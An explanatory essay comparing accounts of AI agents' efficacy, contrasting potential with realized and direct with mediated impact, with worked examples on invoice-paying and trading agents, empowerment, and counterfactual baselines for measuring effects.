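# Defining the efficacy of AI agents: potential or realized impact, direct or mediated impact

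## What "efficacy" means in accounts of AI agents

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions toward a goal with little direction from a person. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, similarly describes agents on its *GenAI* page as programs that complete tasks autonomously on a user's behalf. Most of today's agents are built around a large general-purpose model, usually a language model. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers add "scaffolding" around the model, software that helps it plan, store information and use tools such as a web browser.

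Efficacy is an AI system's power to affect its environment. Several accounts of agents treat it as a matter of degree, but they measure it differently. Some count only what a system does by itself, while others also count what people do because of its output. Most leave it unclear whether efficacy covers the effects a system could have or only those it has had.

No definition of "agent" is generally accepted, and several authors have given up on a yes-or-no test. A driverless car acts on the road without help but can only drive, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but cannot even move a file. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2024) argues that the question of which system is more of an agent need not have an answer, because each may be more agentic in a different respect. An account should therefore give each system a profile across several dimensions. *Characterizing AI Agents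 for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reaches the same approach for a practical reason. Different properties call for different safeguards, so a regulator who knows only that something is an agent does not know which safeguards to ask for.

### From "directness of impact" to "efficacy"

Dung credits the idea of efficacy to Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), whose *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* calls it "directness of impact". This is the degree to which a system's actions "affect the world without mediation or intervention by a human", or "without a human in the loop". The paper lists it as one of four characteristics that tend to raise the agency of an algorithmic system, along with underspecification (the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it), goal-directedness and long-term planning.

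Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers, look through the bibliographies and write the document. A more agentic system would take the topic and do the searching and compiling alone, leaving fewer human steps between the request and the finished document. The document still has no effect until somebody reads it, so the example illustrates directness within a task better than impact on the world.

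Chan and colleagues write that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Yet they deny agency to many highly autonomous factory robots because the robots never act outside the factory and affect only the product they are making. This reason concerns how far an effect reaches, which their definition of directness does not cover.

Dung renames the property and makes it one of five dimensions, alongside goal-directedness, autonomy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). Dung calls a being efficacious when behavior that serves its goals "affects the world, without someone else's mediation or intervention". Unlike the 2023 wording, this definition allows the mediator to be any other being, though Dung expects a human in the typical case, and it requires the effect to come from behavior with a goal. A robot that moved at random would affect things without help, but Dung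 argues that such independence would have no systematic purpose. Dung therefore requires some minimal goal-directedness before a system can score on any other dimension.

Dung also distinguishes autonomy from efficacy more sharply than Chan and colleagues did. Autonomy concerns whether a system can function on its own, and efficacy concerns whether its behavior affects the world directly. A plain chatbot falls short on autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and on efficacy because it produces only text.

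Dung measures efficacy by the human's place in the control loop. With a human in the loop, the system presents information and the person decides and acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can correct it. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), which draws on Dung's profile, describes these arrangements as participatory and supervisory oversight. For Dung, efficacy rises as the person moves from being in the loop to being on it and then out of it, and a language model without tools lacks even minimal efficacy.

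### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "efficacy" more broadly. In an April 2025 preprint, they describe agents on four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) and define efficacy as the ability to "interact with and have a causal impact upon the environment". They find this ability in all seven of the computer science definitions they survey, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook onward, and they hold that an entity without it is not an agent. Their definition does not mention human mediation, though they later include the human as a feature of the environment.

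In their scheme, efficacy depends on how much control the agent has within its environment and how much that environment matters for human life and well-being. They divide the agent's control into four levels of causal impact.

- **Observation only:** the agent can watch its environment but cannot change it.
- **Minor impact** (the matrix has "constrained" for the same level): the agent has few actions, or actions with little effect. The changes are usually local and temporary.
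- **Intermediate impact:** the agent can make substantial and lasting changes, across several parts of the environment, and sometimes leaves it in a new stable state that would not have arisen otherwise.
- **Comprehensive impact:** the agent can reshape the environment in many respects and comes close to controlling it.

The environments are simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment has firm boundaries, and operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent influences the real world only through people, who have to interpret its output, make a decision or carry out an act before it has any effect. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects directly, and nobody can simply undo the result. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then combine the levels with the environments.

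| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

The efficacy levels follow a simple rule, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not state it. Let *i* be 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and let *v* be 0, 1 or 2 for a simulated, mediated or physical environment. Then E = *i* + *v*, except that observation only is always 0. One step up in control therefore raises the level as much as one step up in environment. A robot with a few weak actions, a chatbot with substantial and lasting influence through its users, and a program with near-total command of a simulation all score E.3.

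These three are unlikely to matter equally, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not insist that they do. They call the scores heuristics for use before anyone has seen what a system does. They also say that the weights may need adjusting, and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added as dimensions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the bottom row zeros because, they argue, observation-only systems cannot exert *direct* causal influence. This reason does not justify the zero in the mediated column, where by definition no system directly influences the outside world. That zero makes sense only for a system that gives people nothing to act on.

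The scheme differs from Dung's account in this column. In Dung's account, a chatbot that answers questions in text and has no tools has no efficacy, because a person must act on every answer before anything in the world changes. In the matrix, the same chatbot belongs in the mediated column. If its answers have any influence, it scores at least E.2, the score Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5. If its influence were comprehensive, it would score E.4, above a robot with constrained impact.

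The two accounts serve different purposes, which may explain why they differ. Dung wants to know how much a being's behavior matters without support from others, and crediting a chatbot with its readers' acts would make that harder to judge. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want a rough guide to risk, which would miss whatever influence chatbots have on human decisions if it rated every chatbot's efficacy at zero.

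The difference also matters for experiments. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent and varies a system's autonomy while holding its efficacy fixed. Under Dung's definition, it would be difficult to hold efficacy fixed whenever increasing autonomy meant removing a person's decision from the causal chain, because that would also increase efficacy.

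### Affordances

On either account, an agent's efficacy depends on more than its underlying model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one model can have very different profiles depending on where its developers deploy it and which tools and affordances they attach. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adopts Sharkey and colleagues' definition of affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" available to a system, which in practice means tools, permissions and connections. The primer sorts permissions by whether they let a system read, create or use resources. A model with permission to read a company's order book is in a very different position from the same model with permission to place orders.

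Usage varies a little. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "capabilities" only for the actions a system can carry out, and counts the system's components and access controls among the affordances that make those actions possible. The distinction is useful because a developer can quickly add or withdraw an affordance without changing the model.

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, turn the idea into a scoring method. They read the code that runs an agent, without running it, and rate the agent's possible impact by the actions open to it and the limits on its environment. A system with no tools in a sealed-off software container rates low, and one that can execute any code on the machine where it is installed rates high. "Conversation only" is the lowest level on the scale for actions, which puts Cihon and colleagues closer to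 Dung than to the matrix. But they score human involvement separately, as oversight, so a powerful system that asks permission at every step still rates high on impact, whereas Dung would rate it lower.

### Two questions, four readings

Two questions run through all these accounts, and an author can answer either one without answering the other.

One question is whether efficacy concerns potential or realized impact. Potential impact is the set of effects a system could have under stated conditions, whether or not it ever has them. Realized impact is the set of effects it has caused, measured against a baseline of what would have happened without it. Cihon and colleagues clearly mean potential impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mostly do too, since they refer to an "ability" and to "potential impact". They also say that the matrix combines its two elements "in expectation", which suggests expected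 impact, meaning possible effects weighted by their likelihood. And they write that putting agents into services with hundreds of millions of users leads to dramatic spikes in efficacy, although no cell of the matrix depends on the number of users. Dung's wording allows both readings, since the definition refers to behavior that "affects" the world, while a summary table in the same paper refers to the "ability" to affect it.

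The other question is whether efficacy includes only what a system does itself or also what it does through people. Impact is direct when no human decision or act comes between the system and the effect, and mediated when it happens because a person acts on the system's output. Casper and colleagues contrast a chatbot that writes malicious code, which a user then deploys, with an agent that hacks a website itself. Chan and colleagues count only direct impact, as does Dung, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count both.

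The sources sometimes mix the two traditions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites both Chan and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for its criterion of "environmental interaction", which requires a system to change its environment directly, not merely converse with users. A chatbot at E.2 would not meet this criterion. The index lists "impact" separately and assesses it by search volume and the developer's market value and standing in the industry, which indicate prominence but do not measure effects.

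Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe two systems that help show what difference the answers make: a financial adviser that can only recommend trades, and one that can execute them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first has 100,000 clients, each with $1,000 to invest. Over a month, 10,000 of them follow its advice and move $10 million, of which they would have moved $4 million anyway. The second controls a $200 million fund, but the system's owners barely use it, and it places $200,000 in orders that nobody would otherwise have placed. If the effect is the money moved, with each dollar counted once, the four readings give the following results.

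| Reading of efficacy | Adviser that recommends | Adviser that executes |
|---|---|---|
| Potential, direct only | $0 | $200 million |
| Potential, direct and mediated | $100 million | $200 million |
| Realized, direct only | $0 | $200,000 |
| Realized, direct and mediated | $6 million | $200,000 |

Only the last reading puts the recommending adviser ahead. It is also the hardest to apply, because the $6 million depends on uptake (how many clients followed the advice, and how far) and on a baseline that nobody can observe directly, whereas the potential figures need little more than the size of the accounts. Expected impact would fall in between. If one client in ten is likely to follow the advice, the adviser's $100 million of potential impact becomes $10 million before any allowance for the baseline.

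The matrix also has no column for the adviser that executes trades. The adviser moves no tangible objects, so it does not fit the physical column as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it. It does not fit the mediated column because it needs no human intermediary, or the simulated column because it acts in a real market. The same is true of much of what software agents now do, from sending email to changing a database.

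Since September 2026, both advisers have existed in one product. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the US brokerage was giving all of its roughly 29 million customers access to agents that run on OpenAI or Anthropic models and can research investments as well as trade. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, customers review each trade before the agent places it, unless they turn that setting off. With approvals on, the human is in the loop, and the agent is in effect an adviser that also prepares the order. With approvals off, the human is at most on the loop. For the version it opened to customers' own agents in May, Robinhood (2026) promised a notification for every trade, a live activity feed and a button to disconnect the agent, but warned in the small print that AI-driven strategies can be difficult to monitor or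 stop in real time.

The model and the money in the account are the same on either setting. Switching between the settings changes the agent's efficacy in Dung's sense but hardly changes its potential impact, whether direct or mediated. Roberts reports that Robinhood views both an agent's suggestions and its actions as akin to a customer asking the internet or a friend.

Roberts reports that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents with the earlier, more technical version, and that by late September agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. These figures measure activity, but measuring realized impact would also require knowing which trades the customers would have made anyway. Isolating direct impact would also require knowing how many trades went through without a customer's approval.

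## Efficacy as capacity: what a system could bring about

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property that consists in what a thing would do under certain conditions and that the thing has whether or not those conditions arise. Potential impact is also a disposition, so even a system that nobody has switched on can have it.

People often say what a system could do without stating the conditions. "The agent could empty the account" might mean that it could do so now, or only after its owner raised its spending limit.

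The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses "power" for everything that a thing or an agent could do, and reserves "ability" for an agent's power to perform an action, so a glass has powers but no abilities. Philosophers disagree about what counts as an agent or an action, but potential impact does not depend on the answer, because a system that was not an agent could still have dispositions.

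Other wording in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's paper confirms that they mostly mean potential impact. They call efficacy a loose proxy for an agent's causal power, "the scope of what it can do in domains that matter", and say that their scores apply only "ex ante", before the event. The more precise assessment they would like to see later would also concern capacity, since it would examine how a system "can or cannot influence our world".

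The phrase "in expectation", which they apply to their efficacy matrix, suggests the opposite, but it probably means only "as far as one can tell in advance". Just before using it, they speak of "anticipated variations in efficacy". In statistics, an expectation is an average weighted by probability, and the matrix contains no probabilities.

### Potential and expected impact

Expected impact, unlike potential impact, depends on probabilities. If a system could cause harms of sizes *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its expected harm is *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + ... . Its potential harm is the list of sizes, or the largest of them.

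Potential loss and expected loss can rank systems differently. Suppose one agent pays a firm's invoices, could send a fraudster at most $50,000 a day, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so on any given day. Another agent can issue up to $200 a day in refunds and wrongly pays out the full amount every second day. The invoice agent's potential loss is 250 times as large, but its expected loss is only $50 a day, compared with $100 for the refund agent. A firm that could easily absorb either loss should worry more about the refund agent, but if losing $50,000 would bankrupt the firm, it should worry more about the invoice agent.

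*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) nearly conflates the two. It proposes sorting agents into risk tiers and considers four attributes, including "impact potential", the scope and scale of the consequences of an agent's actions. It also quotes a definition of risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences. Impact potential covers only the size. A regulator who used it alone would put the invoice agent in a higher tier than the refund agent, whatever the probabilities.

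Probabilities also depend on facts outside the system, such as how many people use it and how many fraudsters send it invoices. Expected impact is therefore a forecast, which can change from month to month while the system's capacity stays the same.

### What the assessor holds fixed

A capacity has a definite size only once someone specifies which features of the situation are fixed and which can vary. In the invoice agent example, suppose the firm has $2 million in its account and has connected a language model to the bank's payment software (these figures are also invented). The bank limits payments made with the model's credentials to $50,000 a day. The model's training and instructions lead it to pay only invoices that match an order, and on Monday it has $30,000 worth of these.

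| What the assessor holds fixed | Most that the agent could pay out on Monday |
|---|---|
| The model alone | $0 |
| The model and its tools | $2 million |
| The model, its tools and its permissions | $50,000 |
| The model, its tools, its permissions and its inclination | $30,000 |

The model alone can write a payment instruction but cannot carry it out. If a clerk typed the instruction into the bank's website, the impact would be mediated. With the payment software and no limits, the agent could send everything in the account. The bank's limit cuts this to $50,000, and the agent's habit of checking for an order cuts it to $30,000.

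All four figures are true of the same model on the same day, so two people who disagree about whether the agent has high efficacy may be thinking of different rows.

The $30,000 figure is less secure than the $50,000 one, because it depends on how the model behaves when someone is trying to deceive it. An employee might get the daily limit raised with a phone call to the bank, but a forged invoice with a plausible order number could take the agent from $30,000 to $50,000 without anyone changing a setting.

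Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions for people. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racket and a ball has the *specific* ability to serve, while the same player miles from any court has only the *general* ability. The model alone has at most a general ability to make payments, and the bank connection and credentials give it the specific ability.

The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities from wide ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, narrow abilities depend only on an agent's internal constitution, so two exact duplicates must share them, while wide abilities also depend on the surroundings. The distinction suits AI systems even better than it suits people, because exact copies of a language model are common and exact duplicates of people do not exist. Two copies of a model can have identical narrow abilities while one pays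 invoices and the other only answers questions. A score for "the model" can describe only what the copies share, so a score for efficacy in the world has to describe a particular deployment.

Safeguards can stop a capacity from showing without removing it. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam will not break when struck, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the packing *masks* the disposition. They also imagine a glass that would turn to steel just before a blow landed, and call this *finking*. The bank's daily limit resembles the packing, because it blocks a $2 million payment that the connection could carry. Software that canceled the agent's credentials as soon as the agent began a suspicious payment would resemble the change to steel.

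In either case, the agent would fail if it tried to send $2 million, but it would still have the capacity to do so if someone removed the safeguard. An assessor who tests an agent behind its safeguards measures the protected system. That is the right measurement if the safeguards will stay, but it underestimates what the agent could do if a customer can switch them off.

A system's inclinations are harder to classify. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a person with a pathological aversion to red candy, perhaps because it resembles drops of blood. This person would succeed in taking a piece if they chose to, but they cannot bring themselves to choose it, so Lehrer concluded that they are unable to take one. By the same reasoning, a model whose training made it always refuse a certain kind of payment would be unable to make that payment, whatever its tools and permissions. For an assessor,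 how hard the refusal is to undo matters more than whether it is called inability or disinclination. A refusal that can be overcome by rewording the request should hardly lower the estimate of what the system could do.

Another question is whether efficacy includes what an agent does by accident. The philosopher Alfred Mele points out that anyone who rolls a six was in one sense able to roll it, though they had no control over the die. An agent that deletes the firm's supplier records by mistake was able to delete them only in this simple sense. Dung's definition counts only behavior that serves a system's goals, so it seems to exclude the accident. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask only whether an agent can have a causal impact, which would include it. Their criterion is better for an assessor concerned with harm, because the records are lost whether or not the agent meant to delete them.

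### Confusing a power with its exercise or its vehicle

Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, uses the example of a car that can slow down when its driver presses the brake pedal to distinguish an ability from its exercise and its vehicle, which people confuse with it. The *exercise* of the ability is the actual slowing, and the *vehicle* is the brake mechanism that makes it possible. A parked car still has the ability, and inspecting its brakes only partly shows how well it can brake.

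Kenny describes two long-standing mistakes about abilities. One reduces abilities to their exercises, as Hume did when he called the distinction between a power and its exercise frivolous. The other reduces abilities to their vehicles, as Descartes did when he identified the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. Kenny is interested in the mind, where the corresponding mistakes are to identify the mind with behavior or with the brain.

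Both mistakes are easy to make about AI agents. Rating the invoice agent's efficacy at zero on its first morning, because it has not yet paid anybody, confuses a power with its exercise. Measuring efficacy by the size of the model or the number of its tools confuses a power with its vehicle. A weak model may be unable to use most of its twenty tools, and a strong model may need only one that runs any command on a computer. Cihon and colleagues' method of scoring an agent from its code risks the second mistake because it rates the actions available to the agent without assessing how well the model can use them.

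The political theorist Peter Morriss calls reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that this is not a fallacy if one measures the resources relationally. The power of money, for example, depends on how much money other people have. An agent that controls $2 million could move the price of a tiny company's shares but not that of US government bonds. Dowding's point suggests that a list of an agent's tools and permissions can indicate its efficacy if the assessor compares the list with what the agent would act on or against, such as the size of a market or the defenses of a website.

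Political scientists have long had a similar problem. In everyday speech, people and governments can hold power they never use, but researchers find it much easier to study power when it is used. Steven Lukes, one of the best-known theorists of power, later conceded that his original definition had confused power with its exercise.

Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), tried to make the idea precise. In Dahl's definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl measures the amount of power, *M*, by subtracting one probability from another:

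*M* = P(B does *x*, if A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, if A does not do *w*)

If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes when the president appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance otherwise, then *M* is 0.3. In another of Dahl's examples, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance if Dahl threatens to fail him for not reading it, so *M* is 0.98. This is true even if Dahl never makes the threat, so *M* describes a capacity, measured against what would happen if it weren't used. If a clerk would have paid 95% of the firm's invoices on time and the agent would pay 99%, then by Dahl's method the agent adds only 0.04 to the chance that an invoice is paid on time, however much money it could move.

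Dahl also separates the base of power, such as a president's veto or right to make appointments, from the response it produces. The base is inert until somebody uses it, so we can compare two people's power by their resources only to the extent that we can infer the responses each could get. Dahl argues that there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one figure that shows who has more power. For example, a teacher can almost certainly get ten students to come to an exam, and the police can stop about half of the students who park near Dahl's office from overstaying the time limit. A single efficacy score for a trading agent and a warehouse robot has the same problem, because it depends on weights that somebody has chosen.

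An actor can also succeed without having power, because people sometimes get what they want without doing anything. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) examines attempts by Brian Barry and Keith Dowding to separate power from success. For Barry, the more opposition an actor could overcome, the more power they have. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Dowding defines an actor's power as the probability that acting will get them what they want, across all possible worlds that differ from ours only in what other actors prefer.

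The distinction between what a system has done and what it could do also applies to AI agents. Suppose two agents each collect a million pages from websites whose owners do not object. If owners tried to block them, the first block would stop one agent, while the other could get around most blocks. The second agent has the greater capacity, even though both have the same record.

Lukes and Haglund object that Dowding's choice of what to hold fixed is not neutral. Dowding calls capitalists "systematically lucky" because the structure of society often gives them what they want without effort. Lukes and Haglund reply that political choices shaped this structure, and that countries with a social democratic history, such as those in Scandinavia, have distributed income and power differently. An analysis that takes the structure as given makes those choices harder to see. An assessor who takes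 an agent's permissions as given likewise makes the decisions behind them harder to see. The assessor is correct that the invoice agent could lose at most $50,000 a day, but treats this limit as a fact about the agent when a person chose it and could have chosen differently.

### Four buttons

Empowerment is an attempt to measure the options an agent has. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in a 2005 paper, *Empowerment*, where they state that it quantifies what an agent can potentially do, not what it actually does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a paper also called *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open, because owning one gives them an option.

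The measure comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study communication. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as a signal that it sends through the world to its own sensors. The information flow, *I*(A;S), is the amount that the later sensor reading S reveals about the action A:

*I*(A;S) = *H*(S) − *H*(S|A)

Here *H*(S) is the uncertainty about the reading before one knows the action, and *H*(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The flow depends on how often the agent chooses each action. Empowerment is the largest flow any pattern of choices could produce, which information theorists call the channel's capacity.

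Suppose an agent must press one of four buttons every hour. Each button opens a different valve in a water tank, and the agent can see which valve has opened. Because the button determines which valve opens, *H*(S|A) is zero and the information flow equals *H*(S).

| How the agent presses the buttons | Information flow | Empowerment | Valve openings per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits | 24 |
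| One half the time, one a quarter, two an eighth each | 1.75 bits | 2 bits | 24 |
| Always the same one | 0 bits | 2 bits | 24 |

The agent's empowerment is 2 bits in every row, because four equally likely results carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits and no other pattern carries more. The information flow falls to zero when the agent always presses the same button, since an observer then learns nothing new from the sensor reading. The agent still makes the water run once an hour, so zero information flow means only that its actions do not vary. Measuring what the agent has caused would require comparing the tank with what would have happened to it without the agent.

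Changing the equipment does change the agent's empowerment. If two of the buttons opened the same valve, the agent could produce only three distinct results, and its empowerment would fall to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If someone locked three of the buttons, its empowerment would fall to zero even if the remaining valve could flood a town, because empowerment depends on how many distinct results the agent can choose between, regardless of how much they matter.

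Empowerment also does not depend on what an agent is inclined to do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates the empowerment of a person who shares an environment with a robot. It uses the pattern of actions that gives the maximum to score the person's situation, not to predict what the person will do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of a body in its surroundings and notes that the program controlling the body may achieve less. It specifies the time horizon, how finely results are distinguished, and the energy used. For an AI agent, the counterpart is the row of the invoice table that includes tools and permissions but not inclination.

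An experiment by Klyubin and colleagues shows how strongly empowerment depends on conditions. They placed a simulated agent on a grid with a signal source at the center and gave it a sensor with 16 possible readings, which capped its empowerment at 4 bits. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the set of moves that would give the agent the most empowerment after four steps. The best sets reached 4 bits from starting points near the source but only 2.807 bits from starting points 20 cells away, because four moves were too few to take the agent around to the other side of the source. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, empowerment reached 4 bits at all six starting points they tried.

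Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest in a footnote that empowerment could measure an agent's level of control. They incorrectly write that it takes a value between 0 and 1 in Klyubin and colleagues' work, and they place the borders between their own levels at 0.33 and 0.67. Klyubin and colleagues measure empowerment in bits, so it starts at zero and can exceed 1. The agent with four buttons has an empowerment of 2 bits. In another of the 2005 experiments, the best sensors gave the simulated agent 4.322 bits, which is log₂ of 20, the number of different readings the sensors could show.

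One could repair the proposal by dividing an agent's empowerment by the maximum its environment allows. This would suit the proposal's top level, described as approaching full control of an environment, but it would change the ranking of systems. A device that can only turn one lamp on or off would score 1, because it fully controls a world with two states. An agent with 10 bits of empowerment in an environment that allows 40 would score 0.25 and count as having only a minor impact, although it could choose among 1,024 outcomes.

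*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes empowerment as influence on the world that the agent can *perceive*, which also limits it as a measure of efficacy. Klyubin and colleagues restrict it in this way deliberately. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the result, they do not count it as part of the patient's control. This restriction makes sense for a theory of how an animal should choose where to go, but it is wrong for an assessment of harm. An invoice agent that received no confirmation of its payments would have no empowerment over money that had left the account. An assessor would need to measure the effects on other people, whether or not the agent could perceive them.

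### The case for assessing capacity

The usual reason for reading efficacy as potential impact is practical, and one can set it out in steps:

1. People assess an agent's efficacy in order to choose safeguards, such as limits on its permissions.
2. An agent can do harm that nobody can undo, so some safeguards have to be in place before it acts.
3. Before deployment, an agent has no record of effects in the world.
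4. After deployment, its record covers only what the agent and its users have tried, in the circumstances that happened to arise.
5. So the choice of safeguards has to rest at least partly on what the agent could do.

This argument is strong, but only for choosing safeguards. A court deciding who pays for a loss needs to know what the agent did, and the agent's unused capacities may be irrelevant. When a new agent replaces an older version, the older version's record is useful only as evidence of what the new one could do. A developer who treats that record as a kind of record for the new agent is therefore still judging the new agent by its capacity.

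An agent's record is limited evidence of how it would handle situations it has not faced. If the invoice agent has worked for a year without a mistake, but nobody sent it a forged invoice in that time, it could still lose $50,000 on the day somebody does. A record that included several failed attempts at fraud would be much better evidence of how it handles forgeries than a longer record without any.

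Still, capacity only partly determines which safeguards an agent needs. Two agents with the same capacity may need quite different safeguards if one is a hundred times as likely to do harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to avoid both weak safeguards for high-impact systems and needless burdens on low-impact ones. An assessor who looked only at the worst possible case would often impose such burdens.

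Critics can object that almost anything is possible with enough time and help. A chatbot could run a power station if engineers spent a year connecting it to the controls. If such cases count, every system has enormous potential impact and the measure is useless.

A good reply comes from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the modal analysis of ability, on which an agent has an ability if it performs the action in some possible world that meets a stated condition. An assessor can likewise ask what the chatbot could do within a day, with its present tools and without the help of engineers. This excludes the power station. The result then depends heavily on the conditions chosen, and a developer who wanted a low score could choose narrow ones. Publishing the conditions with the score would at least let others see this. Reporting the score under several sets of conditions, as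 in the invoice table, would be better still.

Another objection is that tests can miss a capacity. A good golfer who misses an easy putt has not lost the ability to make it. Similarly, an agent may fail a test because of a badly worded prompt or a missing tool, then succeed after deployment. A single success can also mislead, because it may be due to luck.

Repeated testing deals with part of this problem. The philosopher Romy Jaster proposes that a person has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. A hundred failures across varied attempts are much better evidence of an agent's inability than one failure, though still not proof. For harm, however, even a very low success rate may matter. An agent that could break into a bank once in a thousand tries would not count as able to do it in Jaster's sense, but it would still put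 the bank at risk.

A success in a test, if it was not a fluke, shows that the agent can do at least that much, while its permissions, if they really hold, set an upper limit. If an agent has a working daily limit of $50,000, we know without a test that it cannot send $60,000 in a day. Information theory provides a similar limit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* notes that empowerment over *T* steps cannot exceed *T* times log₂ of the number of available actions. The agent with four buttons can therefore have at most 4 bits of empowerment over two hours, whatever program controls it.

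A ceiling of this kind fails if a flaw in the software lets the agent act in a way nobody listed. It also excludes almost nothing for agents with broad permissions, such as those that can run any program or send any message to any stranger, so the assessor has to fall back on testing.

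## Efficacy as effect: what a system has actually caused

Realized impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the system. If *Y* is some quantity of interest, such as the number of invoices a firm pays on time, then

realized impact = *Y*(what happened) − *Y*(baseline)

The firm can look up the first figure in its books, but an assessor has to decide what "without the system" means and then estimate the second.

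### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices in a year and pays 9,900 of them on time. (These figures are invented, like those in the later examples about invoices, trades and spending.)

| What would have happened otherwise | Paid on time without the agent | Realized impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays the invoices | 0 | 9,900 |
| A clerk pays them | 9,500 | 400 |
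| An older program pays them | 9,800 | 100 |

A baseline of "no system" could mean either of the first two rows. If the agent vanished overnight and nothing else changed, nobody would pay the invoices, so the 9,900 measures how much the firm now depends on the agent. The 400 measures what the firm gained by choosing the agent, since it would otherwise have kept a clerk.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, let the baseline vary with the question, comparing a drug with a placebo and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice. A template in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes the question of whether a system outperforms both the status quo and simpler alternatives without AI. The invoice agent could easily outperform the clerk but do no better than a $20 spreadsheet add-on.

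Comparing the situation before and after the agent arrived is easier, but it credits the agent with everything else that changed. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with agents trained to avoid needless disruption through penalties for departures from a baseline. In one simulated world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner while the agent crosses the room. When the baseline was the starting state, the diner's eating the sushi counted as a disruption, so the agent learned to take the dish off the belt. The agent left the sushi alone when the baseline was instead what would have happened if it had done nothing.

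### Net and gross effects

Gains and losses can offset each other. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive, a net gain of 30 percentage points over no treatment. But the first treatment kills nobody, while half of the patients the second kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. Richens and colleagues prove that the net effect equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which is 30 − 0 for the first treatment and 40 − 10 for the second.

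*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives different figures for the same treatments, partly because it compares each treatment with the other as well as with no treatment. A patient who dies after the first treatment may then count as harmed if the second would have worked. The paper calculates that the first treatment harms 16% of patients and the second harms 20%. Gross harm therefore depends on the baseline too.

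Totals also leave the invoice agent's gross effects uncertain. The agent paid 400 more invoices on time than the clerk would have. It may have paid 400 that the clerk would have missed and missed none that the clerk would have paid, or it may have gained 500 and missed 100. The firm's annual figures are the same in both cases, but in the second, the suppliers who sent those 100 invoices are worse off than they would have been with the clerk.

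Gross effects fit the idea of efficacy better than net effects do. A financial agent that doubled the savings of half its clients and wiped out the savings of the other half could have a net effect of zero, but its causal impact would still be large. Net effects are more useful to someone deciding whether to keep the agent.

### Two agents and one order

Two trading agents, A and B, work for the same fund. Both decide the fund should buy $500,000 of a company's shares, and they send identical orders at the same moment. The fund's software merges duplicate orders, so the fund buys the shares once.

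| Agents removed | What the fund would have bought | Realized impact of those agents |
|---|---|---|
| A only | $500,000 | $0 |
| B only | $500,000 | $0 |
| A and B | $0 | $500,000 |

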